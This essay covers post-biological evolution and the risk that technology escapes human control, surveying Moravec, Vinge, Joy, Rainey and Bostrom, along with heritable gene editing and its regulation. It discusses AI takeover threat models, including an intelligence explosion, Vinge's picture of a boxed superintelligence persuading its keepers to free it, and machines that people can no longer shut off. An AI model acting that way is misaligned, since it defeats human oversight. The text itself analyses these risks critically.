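# Post-biological evolution and the risk that technological change runs away from human control

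## What post-biological evolution means and where the idea comes from

Post-biological evolution is evolution whose main units are uploaded minds, AI systems or other artefacts instead of organisms that reproduce through DNA. An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain, and nobody has made one yet. People already routinely copy and modify AI systems, but it is an open question whether this is evolution or could become evolution.

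Interest in post-biological evolution comes partly from curiosity about where intelligence goes in the long run and partly from worry. Living things evolved for billions of years without anyone directing the process. Machines that copied themselves with variations might also evolve without direction, but much faster, and might come to have whatever traits help them copy themselves, whether or not people value those traits.

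Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the word "postbiological" in his 1988 book *Mind Children* for a world in which machines descended from human culture have displaced the human race. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) defined a postbiological universe more mildly, as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, though biological creatures may still live in it and even do well. Dick thought that a civilisation more than 1,000 years into its computer age would almost certainly have become postbiological, because any society able to raise its intelligence will either do so or suffer for failing to. That "almost certainly" looks too strong, since Dick concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and the prediction therefore relies on extrapolating current trends.

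### Three routes away from biology

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an essay adapted from the book, describes three routes to post-biological evolution: people could alter human beings, upload human minds, or build artificial agents with no human ancestor.

Moravec saw little promise in altering humans. Designers could use simulation to plan successive generations of people, much as engineers plan aircraft, and give them better brains and bodies fit for space. But these people would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more hopeful about joining people to computers because, he argued, the human brain already embodies solutions to the hardest design problems. Altered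 humans who reproduce through DNA do not strictly fit the definition above. They belong to the subject because design would have begun to replace chance in their heredity, and because a person could keep adding machine parts until the biological parts did little of the thinking.

Moravec imagined uploading a mind with the help of a robot surgeon, which scans the outermost layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces its signals. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and simulation, and notices no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves on to the next, down to the brainstem. The resulting program can run a thousand times faster than the brain did. It is relevant to evolution because its owner can edit it and copy it into a second machine, which means that people themselves can be copied.

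The only human thing artificial agents start with is their makers' purposes. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to sell first to factories and then to households, gaining the ability to learn and later an internal model of the world. He also expected a robot that adapted slowly to lose its market to a rival manufacturer's product, which is already a kind of selection by customers.

Moravec's account gives little support to the idea that uploads would be safer than artificial agents, even though uploads, unlike artificial agents, would begin with human memories and motives. He expected uploads to suppress their boredom and trade memories with one another, until most of what each one remembered had happened to someone else.

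### Selection without DNA

Selection requires that the members of a population vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many copies each member leaves. The variants that leave more copies then become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Biologists call the rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment its fitness. Fitness does not measure worth, so a junk program that spreads to every computer in a building counts as very fit.

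None of the conditions requires a particular molecule, because a computer file can make copies resemble their originals just as DNA can. In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) start from the view that life is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter, since our bodies replace most of their cells many times over. They then compare a computer virus with a list of the properties of living things. The virus stores a description of itself, copies that description onto new disks and draws on the host computer's energy much as a biological virus draws on a cell's. It falls short on evolution because it lacks usable variation. A random change to its code almost always breaks it, so the viruses of the time changed mainly when human programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin thought that making self-copying patterns robust enough to vary, and so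 to grow more complex, was probably the central problem of their field.

Machines could also inherit in a way that animals cannot. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass the stretch on to its calves, though the naturalist Lamarck believed that it did. Human culture does work in Lamarck's way, because people teach what they have learned, and Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to use what they learned to design their offspring. In their example, a giraffe decides that a longer neck would be useful and engineers its offspring to have one. Such variation is deliberate rather than accidental, but selection still acts on it, because some designs can leave more copies than others.

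A small sum shows how the process runs. Take 100 programs. One belongs to a variant whose numbers grow by 10 per cent in each copying cycle, and the other 99 grow by 5 per cent. The variant makes up half the population when the two groups are equal, after *n* cycles:

1 × 1.10ⁿ = 99 × 1.05ⁿ

(1.10 / 1.05)ⁿ = 99

n = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.05) = 4.595 / 0.0465 ≈ 98.8

That is about 99 cycles. After 50 cycles the variant still has only about 9 per cent of the population, and an observer might well dismiss it. Once it reaches half, another 99 cycles take it to 99 per cent. The speed of the takeover depends only on the ratio of the growth rates, so if the others grew by 9 per cent instead of 5, the variant would need about 503 cycles to reach half. None of the others has to die for this to happen. When the two groups are equal, the variant has about 12,500 members and the others have about 12,400,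 which is 125 times their original 99, even though their share of the population has fallen to about half. If memory or electricity ran out earlier, their numbers would have to fall as well.

The time this takes depends on the length of each cycle. With a human generation of 25 years, 99 cycles take almost 2,500 years. Programs that copied once a day would need just over three months, and programs that copied once an hour would need about four days. Copying a file is quick, so software is limited by the supply of computers to run the copies and the time needed to produce a variant worth copying, neither of which depends much on how long humans take to grow up.

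Some writers think a change of this kind would rank among the largest in the history of life, which are known as major transitions. A major transition is a rare change in the units of evolution or in how they store heritable information. The standard example is single cells joining into multicellular organisms. The older units can survive such a change, as cells do inside a body, but they no longer live independently. Farmer and Belin do not use the term, but they describe a similar series. Self-reproduction let organisms pass patterns on to the future, culture let people pass on what they had learned, and artificial life would let organisms redesign their own physical form. They argue that each step sped up evolution as a whole. The series is suggestive, but it is very short to use for predicting the next step.

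### From Butler to Joy

People began comparing machines with species soon after *On the Origin of Species* was published. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the nineteenth-century history of the comparison, credits the botanist Asa Gray with perhaps the first published version. In 1860 Gray wrote that boats suited to no particular purpose slowly go out of use and become "extinct species".

Three years later, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler added the question of who ends up in charge. Butler argued that people shape machines by selecting the useful ones, much as natural selection shapes animals, yet these machines could become people's masters and keep them as kindly as people keep dogs and horses.

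The idea reached computing early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such arguments, reports that in 1951 Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at such work could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

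Moravec added in 1988 that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass from machine to machine and no longer need human bodies. He welcomed this prospect. Farmer and Belin, in a paper published in a 1991 volume, argued that self-reproducing artificial organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years because they would be profitable, whether or not scientists chose to study them.

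Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He doubted that anyone could prevent it, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the concern to more technologies. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (machines of molecular size) share the danger that they can replicate. Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, one bot can become many, and a small group might need only knowledge to make the first.

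Their record on dates is mixed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. The period Vinge predicted has four years left.

### What "losing control" can mean

Writers on this subject use "control" for at least three things, and a good deal of disagreement comes from sliding between them.

People can lose control over what is copied. Farmer and Belin recall the program that spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, in the autumn of 1988 and brought computing to a standstill at many universities and national laboratories. Once it was loose, nobody chose which machines it entered, but operators could still stop it by disconnecting computers and cleaning them.

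People can lose control over the direction of change even while approving every copy. In Butler's letter, engineers and owners pick the more useful machine each time, and more and more people end up spending their lives tending machines, a result nobody chose. Joy mentions a milder case from medicine, where doctors prescribed antibiotics to kill bacteria and overuse produced resistant strains.

People can also lose the ability to stop the machines, either because the machines resist or because people have come to depend on them. In Farmer and Belin's worst case, the machines are self-reproducing weapons that humanity could not dismantle even after agreeing to do so. Butler, writing about dependence, jokingly proposed that his readers destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

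These losses call for different remedies. A reliable lock on copying would have dealt with the 1988 program, but it would do nothing about a market in which every buyer wants the more capable machine. Even if humans keep control, it remains open which humans have it. Joy quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Half of the passage describes a future in which a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines and everyone else is superfluous to that elite.

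### Fast runaway and slow drift

Control could go quickly or slowly, and the two stories rest on different mechanisms.

The fast one is Good's intelligence explosion. It is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Today's systems already do some of this work. A runaway can happen within a single lineage, meaning a line of descent such as a family of AI models built from one another, without a population or competitors. Vinge expected the explosion to outpace every earlier technical revolution and transform the world, perhaps within months or even days. He thought the researchers who set it off might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He also thought that locking the system up would not help for long, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its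 own time to think up helpful advice that would also set it free.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether each improvement speeds up the next by more than the remaining, harder problems slow it down. Vinge acknowledged that this might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might stall when chips became too complicated for anyone to automate their design.

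Humans could lose control through slow drift, without an intelligence explosion and arguably without any machine much cleverer than a person. In the other half of the passage that Joy quotes, people hand decisions to machines one at a time because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without any machine seizing power or any human surrendering it. Joy also cites a later argument by Moravec about competition. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from North America eliminated nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec added that no such market exists, and that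 taxes on robot labour might keep people in comfort for a long while. The outcome of slow drift therefore depends on politics, and specifically on whether people can jointly refuse, or at least tax, something that benefits each of them individually.

The computer designer Danny Hillis tried to reassure Joy by telling him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But gradual change may not be reassuring. The calculation with the 100 programs suggests that a group can grow richer in every cycle and notice nothing wrong while its share of the total falls from 99 per cent to half. Drift could also end in a runaway if people hand over decisions about the design of better AI.

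## Changing humans themselves: heritable gene editing and union with machines

Moravec saw little promise in altering human beings, but it is the only one of the three routes on which somebody has already done what most of the world had agreed not to do. It is therefore a good test of how well control works in practice. Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so the resulting person can pass the change on, whereas ordinary gene therapy changes cells in, for example, a patient's liver, and the change normally ends with that patient.

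### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and he targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Some people inherit a 32-letter deletion in both copies of this gene and strongly resist HIV. To edit the embryos, he used CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen spot and leaves the cell to repair the break. The repairs did not reproduce the natural deletion, and in one twin only one of the two copies changed. The editing had little to offer the girls anyway, because clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child.

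A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The court also found that his team had forged ethics papers and that a third edited child had been born. A scientist, a few colleagues and some willing couples had made the decision for everyone, and the state stepped in only when the children already existed.

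McCarthy (2026), *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, still describes He Jiankui as the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation. This is encouraging, but others may have done so in secret. The article is about a girl who died after an experimental, non-heritable gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital in 2025. The hospital's ethics board judged the death "definitely related" to the treatment, yet neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public, and journalists uncovered it in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that the authorities fired two researchers in November, after investigators found that the ethics committee had approved the study on insufficient safety evidence. The death stayed hidden for months even at a leading hospital, so a small clinic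 could presumably hide the birth of a healthy edited baby for longer.

### What the rules forbid

In 2021, China made implanting an edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The laws of 70 countries rule out heritable editing, according to Hunt (2026) in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*.

The American ban is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to yearly spending bills since 2015. The rider, quoted in a 2023 letter from ERLC, a Southern Baptist policy body, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money even to acknowledge an application for a trial with heritably modified embryos. It also treats any such application as never received, so no trial can lawfully take place. The ban lapses if Congress leaves the rider out. That nearly happened in 2019, when Representative Robert Aderholt had to reintroduce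 it at a hearing that Scientific American covered. Opponents of the rider argued that the FDA should be able to review such applications as it reviews any other new therapy. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, on the spending legislation for 2027, lists the ban again.

The rider does not cover laboratory work. A separate provision bars federal money for research with human embryos, so Americans who edit embryos in the lab need private or other non-federal funds. One surely unintended effect is that the people with the most money for this work may be those who hope to sell it.

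Scientists have asked for firmer restrictions. In 2019 a group that included two of CRISPR's pioneers called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, in which countries would pledge not to allow edited pregnancies for a fixed period. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 said that the safety evidence and the public debate were both incomplete. In May 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated, as Undark reports, that research on the risks would take "much more than a decade", and warned that enhancement for a privileged few could start a new branch of human evolution. These statements are not binding, and there is no treaty.

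### What laboratories can do

The safety argument against editing embryos is still strong, though weaker than it was in 2018. When CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of an embryo's DNA, the repair can go badly wrong, and experiments published in 2020 showed that embryos could lose a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

Two teams reported in June 2026 that they had used base editing on donated human embryos. Kathy Niakan's group at Cambridge used it to study NANOG, a gene that helps establish the first cell types. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University changed single letters in a gene that regulates cholesterol and in one for fetal haemoglobin. Egli's team had found that the messenger RNA in earlier procedures harmed the embryos, so they supplied a laboratory-made protein instead. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some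 CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that they then detected no chromosomal alterations and that the embryos survived longer. In their preprint, Egli's team call clinical use premature.

In both studies, according to Hunt, the editor still sometimes altered DNA outside its target, and some embryos became mosaics, in which only some of the cells carried the intended edit. Mosaicism is the harder problem because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and those cells may be fine while others are not. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, pointed out to Hunt that the method can be fully tested only through a pregnancy and a child.

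### Companies, and who decides

Several start-ups are nonetheless preparing for a change in the rules. In October 2025, the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, relayed news that Lucas Harrington had secured $30 million for Preventive, the largest known investment in the field. Manhattan Genomics, another 2025 start-up, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Preventive and Origin Genomics both say they aim to prevent inherited disease. Bootstrap Bio, which is somewhat older, also wants to enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

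Medical need alone would give embryo-editing companies a very small market. Most couples at risk can already have several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which Undark cites, put such cases at fewer than a dozen American births a year. Sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa might add thousands of couples, but they are unlikely customers for a Californian start-up. A company that wants a large market will have to edit embryos for people who could have used screening, or sell enhancement. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that enhancement was the only point. Tie denies any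 interest in enhancement. Many experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, because so many genes affect it.

Many parties share the decision. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and the related method of prime editing, forbids licensees to modify the human germline. Congress decides whether the FDA may open an application. The company chooses the country in which to work, a clinic agrees to implant the embryo, and the parents consent. The child and its descendants have no say. These roles can overlap. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who want to spare their children a hereditary cancer risk and who have invested in Origin and donated three embryos to it.

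A developer does not necessarily have to get past all of these barriers. A company that Congress refuses can go abroad, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Berry thought that with enough money someone could implant an edited embryo in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use gene editing reluctantly, because other parents do or because their child would otherwise face discrimination. Families could then approve every edit without anyone having chosen the combined effect on the population.

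### The pace of human generations

At least it would go slowly. IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023. Suppose clinics gave every IVF baby the same edit in both copies of a gene, that the edit had no effect on how many children people had, and that edited people married at random. In each generation, the unedited share of gene copies would shrink to 97.4 per cent of what it had been. Half of all copies of the gene would carry the edit after *n* generations:

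0.974ⁿ = 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.974 ≈ 26.3

At 25 years a generation, that is about 660 years. If half of all parents chose the edit, though, it would take one generation. The pace depends on how many parents choose it, and natural selection has little effect.

The slowness gives legislators time, but it also delays the evidence. The first edited twins are only eight, and any effects on their own children will not show for many years. The slowness is also a problem for people who want editing as an answer to AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group behind the Berkeley conference, told Undark that he hopes a more intelligent generation could steer humanity away from destruction by AI. A child conceived in 2027 would not reach adulthood until the mid-2040s, so AI developers would have to wait nearly two decades for that generation.

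### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

People might also move beyond ordinary biology without changing their genes, by becoming inseparable from their machines. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* whether humans and AI could become one "evolutionary individual", a unit that selection acts on as a whole. Their main precedent is the merger of two ancient microbes into the complex cell, one of the major transitions in evolution. Their opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), imagines an AI that does not replicate but is spread through the world's institutions, where it learns from people and shapes them in turn. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), humans might then become subcomponents of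 an entity that AI coordinates.

Such an AI would be very powerful, but it would not yet be half of a new individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) distinguishes three routes by what reproduces.

On the first route, AI persists without reproducing. Developers retrain a system and carry its improvements into the next version, while the system influences how people live and perhaps who has children. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. They can change the conditions under which humans evolve, but only humans still reproduce, so no new unit of selection appears. In a borderline case, institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

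The second route starts with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and form their own lineages. People could enter partnerships with them, as animals do with useful microbes. The partners' interests might conflict, so some mechanism would have to enforce cooperation. If a human lineage and an AI lineage became reliably coupled, selection could start to act on the pair as a single unit.

Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. In this route, AI becomes part of what parents pass on to their children, which need not involve changing egg or sperm. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. The child then inherits both the parents' genes and the algorithms those parents have shaped. The two must be inherited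 together, because if children got their parents' genes and a stranger's AI, every successful combination would break up after one generation and selection would have nothing to build on.

The 2023 paper supports this with an experiment on bacteria. Rainey's colleagues put equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and one green, into 60 small wells, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the communities and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest, the mixtures survived. Selection on pairs can therefore outweigh selection within them, even if the partners start with no tie to each other. But the researchers did the choosing and the copying. Rainey relies on a separate theoretical model to argue that the partners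 can then evolve ways of staying together without the experimenter.

### Dependence is not joint reproduction

People already rely on AI for decisions and memory, and *Instrumental succession* (2026) treats this growing reliance as a merger in progress. It calls the merger "a present reality" because language models consist of abstractions from human thought. That describes where AI came from, but it doesn't establish whether a person and an AI produce offspring pairs that resemble them, as Rainey's standard requires.

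Rainey supplies the best counterexample, which is language. Every child acquires one, and human society is unthinkable without it. Yet *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (preprint version of October 2025) holds that language does not make a new individual, because it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. Hammers and beaver dams do not make one either, because each generation has to build them again.

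Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. But he also remarks that humans and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if mothers passed the microbes on at birth and no others moved in afterwards. AI is far from meeting the equivalent condition at present. A company supplies the same model to millions of unrelated families and replaces it long before their children grow up, and anyone can switch to a competitor. Whatever a family's assistant has learned about the parents is a small addition to a model that all its users share. For the third route to open, that addition would have to persist for generations and affect how many children people have.

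It would also run at the speed of human births, like gene editing. A suggestion near the end of the 2026 paper avoids this limit. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The offspring firm would resemble its parent, and markets would favour the firms that copied best. Rainey expects such firms to keep the people who complied with the AI's routines. This seems the most plausible version of the idea, because it needs no law about children and a new firm takes months rather than decades to set up.

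Biological precedent does not guarantee that humans would control the result of a union with machines. When the complex cell formed, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) he calls such a change not "necessarily threatening", since in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more stable forms of organisation emerged. Humans would still lose autonomy if they were the parts.

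A legislature would at least have to decide openly whether to pass the law about devices, and it could refuse. The law would also give a state or religious group the means to bias what every child inherits, which Rainey names as the worst case. In 2023 he called a human–AI transition "imminently realizable". He has since become more careful, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that his later paper does not predict a merger and only sets out how one could be recognised. Even a human–AI pair that passed the test might not share a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, leaves open the further question of what would make the pair a single cognitive individual.

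### Brain emulation and implants

Unlike the changes described so far, an upload would not keep the human body or its 25-year generations. The economy of copied workers that the economist Robin Hanson describes depends on uploads, but published brain research is a long way from producing one. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but for decades the map was not enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simplified computer model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Copying a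 particular person would also require knowing how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning, which a wiring diagram does not record.

Implants have reached patients, though for much narrower purposes. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a paralysed man in January 2024, which let him move a computer cursor by thought. The company reported 12 recipients by September 2025. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. These devices read signals for movement or speech but do not take over memory or reasoning. They also do not advance Rainey's third route, because the decoding software fits one person's neurons and would be of little use to that person's child.

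## Bostrom's uploaded minds and the case for a single world authority

It is possible to ask what selection would do to a population of uploads long before anyone can make one. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that it might slowly eliminate everything people value while civilisation went on growing richer and more complex. In that case, he thought, only a single world authority could prevent the loss. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, where he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute. His argument comes down to five premises:

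1. The good results of evolution so far give little reason to expect good results in future.
2. Once minds can copy and redesign themselves, the fittest agents may be unconscious, or conscious but with nothing to enjoy.
3. If those are the fittest agents, everyone else will lose ground to them under free competition.
4. Nobody could reliably stop such agents from appearing, so society would have to change which agents are fit.
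5. Only a singleton could keep that up for long.

A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a government. He concludes that if evolution tends by default towards the outcome in premise 2, people can avoid it in the long run only by forming a singleton. He says he is not predicting that outcome, which he calls possible but not probable. He sees no strong reason for or against treating it as the default.

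### The optimistic view

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Evolution began with simple replicators and produced animals with minds, then language and reason. Culture and technology have since given billions of people longer and richer lives. The Panglossian concludes that biological, cultural and technological evolution will continue to produce good results.

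Bostrom objects that the past success may have been luck, and that people are badly placed to tell. Their evidence suffers from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. Suppose life begins on a million planets. On an optimistic hypothesis, nearly all of them produce intelligent observers. On a pessimistic one, life dies out too early on 99.9 per cent of them, which leaves 1,000. The observers on those 1,000 planets all look back on an unbroken record of success, exactly as they would if the optimists were right. Given that somebody is there to look, the record is certain on both hypotheses:

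P(record | optimistic) / P(record | pessimistic) = 1 / 1 = 1

By Bayes's rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. Bostrom allows that a close study of evolutionary history might overcome the problem, but he does not attempt one.

The selection effect applies more strongly to the evolution of intelligent life than to the past three centuries. People would still have been around to observe history if life expectancy had stayed at its 1700 level, so the recent gains are some evidence of a trend toward progress. Bostrom's other objection still applies to them, because even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it could change. The rest of the paper is about how that might happen.

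### Minds that outsource themselves

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, as modules and connect one upload's modules to another's. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so uploads have a reason to standardise. An upload stops using its own arithmetic to do its accounts and rents a better module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life.

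Some uploads would rather keep their own abilities, like people today who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They would be less efficient and would lose out over time. The survivors might be single modules, or vast colonies of them, with no structure that resembles a human mind.

Bostrom does not say at which point in the scenario consciousness disappears, but relies on comparisons with things that already exist. A corporation is made of conscious people, but hardly anyone thinks the corporation itself feels pain, and nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of computer code. A society could in principle consist entirely of structures like these, some of them cleverer than anything alive today, and contain nobody whose welfare mattered. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a society a "Disneyland with no children". He thinks a conscious mind on silicon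 matters as much as one made of neurons, so the problem would be the lack of consciousness, not the lack of biology.

It might instead be more efficient for an upload to keep its faculties together. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module, so the most efficient bundle could be about as complex as a person. Bostrom points to the economist Ronald Coase's work on why firms exist. Firms do some work in-house because finding and contracting with outsiders has costs, and an upload would face the same choice about its faculties. Bostrom responds that human minds may be the best design only for brains, whose parts nobody can copy or rewire at will. That is a fair reason to doubt that human-like minds would last, but it doesn't show that they would disappear.

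### Would competition remove consciousness?

Premise 2 has the least evidence behind it, because nobody knows what consciousness does. If consciousness comes with certain kinds of thinking, such as flexible planning, an agent could not drop it without thinking worse. But if other machinery can do the same work with fewer resources, competition would favour that machinery. Bostrom needs only the second case to be possible, which makes the premise hard to refute but gives no basis for judging how worried anyone should be.

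Scott Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, went further. He argued that harsh competition between minds able to edit themselves and one another *necessarily* removes whatever is not directly productive, including love, family and art. "Necessarily" seems too strong. Competition removes a trait only if the trait is a competitive disadvantage, a variant without it appears, and those who have the trait cannot protect what they have. Alexander assumes that every agent ends up behaving perfectly optimally, and he allows a million years for the last exceptions to die out. He also thought a singleton was the more likely future.

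Competition might even preserve consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent AI could be unconscious because it would find everything easy and never need the effortful processing that people do consciously. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, replies that superintelligences would have to compete with one another, so they would not find everything easy. If Schneider is right about effort and Schwitzgebel about competition, the competition that Bostrom fears would keep minds conscious. But effort may accompany consciousness only in brains, and a machine might work on a hard problem without experiencing anything.

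### Workers with nothing to enjoy

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives. People find much of the meaning of their lives in things they do for their own sake, such as jokes, love, games, music, friendship and bringing up children. The inclination to do these things helped human ancestors leave descendants, but Bostrom suggests that in a future economy the fittest workers might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Their world would have lost most of what makes life valuable.

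The uploads' work might not make them miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he left this question open there. Selection would probably favour people who like working, and uploads need not suffer injuries, but it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder. If the uploads were content, their lives would be less bleak than the scenario's name suggests, though they would still lack friendship and humour.

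The agents at risk in both scenarios are those Bostrom calls eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. These agents, which include nearly every human being, are conscious and spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake.

### Why present comfort is a poor guide

Part of Bostrom's explanation for why eudaemonic life is so common, even though it uses so many resources, is that humans are in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires no longer fit the conditions in which they live. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children instead. Those desires used to be enough to make people reproduce, but contraception has since separated sex from reproduction.

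Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would eventually lead people to have more children. People might come to dislike contraception instinctively, or to want descendants for their own sake. Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the data he used.

Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) put recent growth at about 3 per cent a year for the world economy and just over 1 per cent for population. The number of uploaded minds might double in days, and without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence level, where an agent has just enough to maintain or copy itself and nothing to spare for hobbies or other leisure.

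Disequilibrium cannot be the whole explanation, because people danced and decorated themselves in the Stone Age, when their desires did fit their surroundings. Biologists explain much of this behaviour as display that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so a peahen can trust the tail as a sign of health. Wit and poetry may work in a similar way. One could therefore hope that play, art and perhaps consciousness would survive among uploads as proof of other good qualities.

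Bostrom gives three replies. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might be able to prove their quality using fewer resources. Banks already judge borrowers by their financial statements rather than their watches, and an auditor might inspect an upload's mind directly. Third, much extravagant display has no value in itself, so any display that survived among uploads might have little value either. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great stores of wealth.

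The point about auditors is the most persuasive, because they can inspect software more directly than anyone can inspect a suitor. Schwitzgebel is more hopeful, arguing that evolution often rewards cooperation, that sexual selection might favour artistic taste or benevolence, and that selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Sexual selection would have little effect on uploads that copy themselves. Selection between groups does not depend on sex, so Bostrom's replies do not defeat that part of Schwitzgebel's argument, although loyal agents could still be dull.

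### Extinction or a shrinking share

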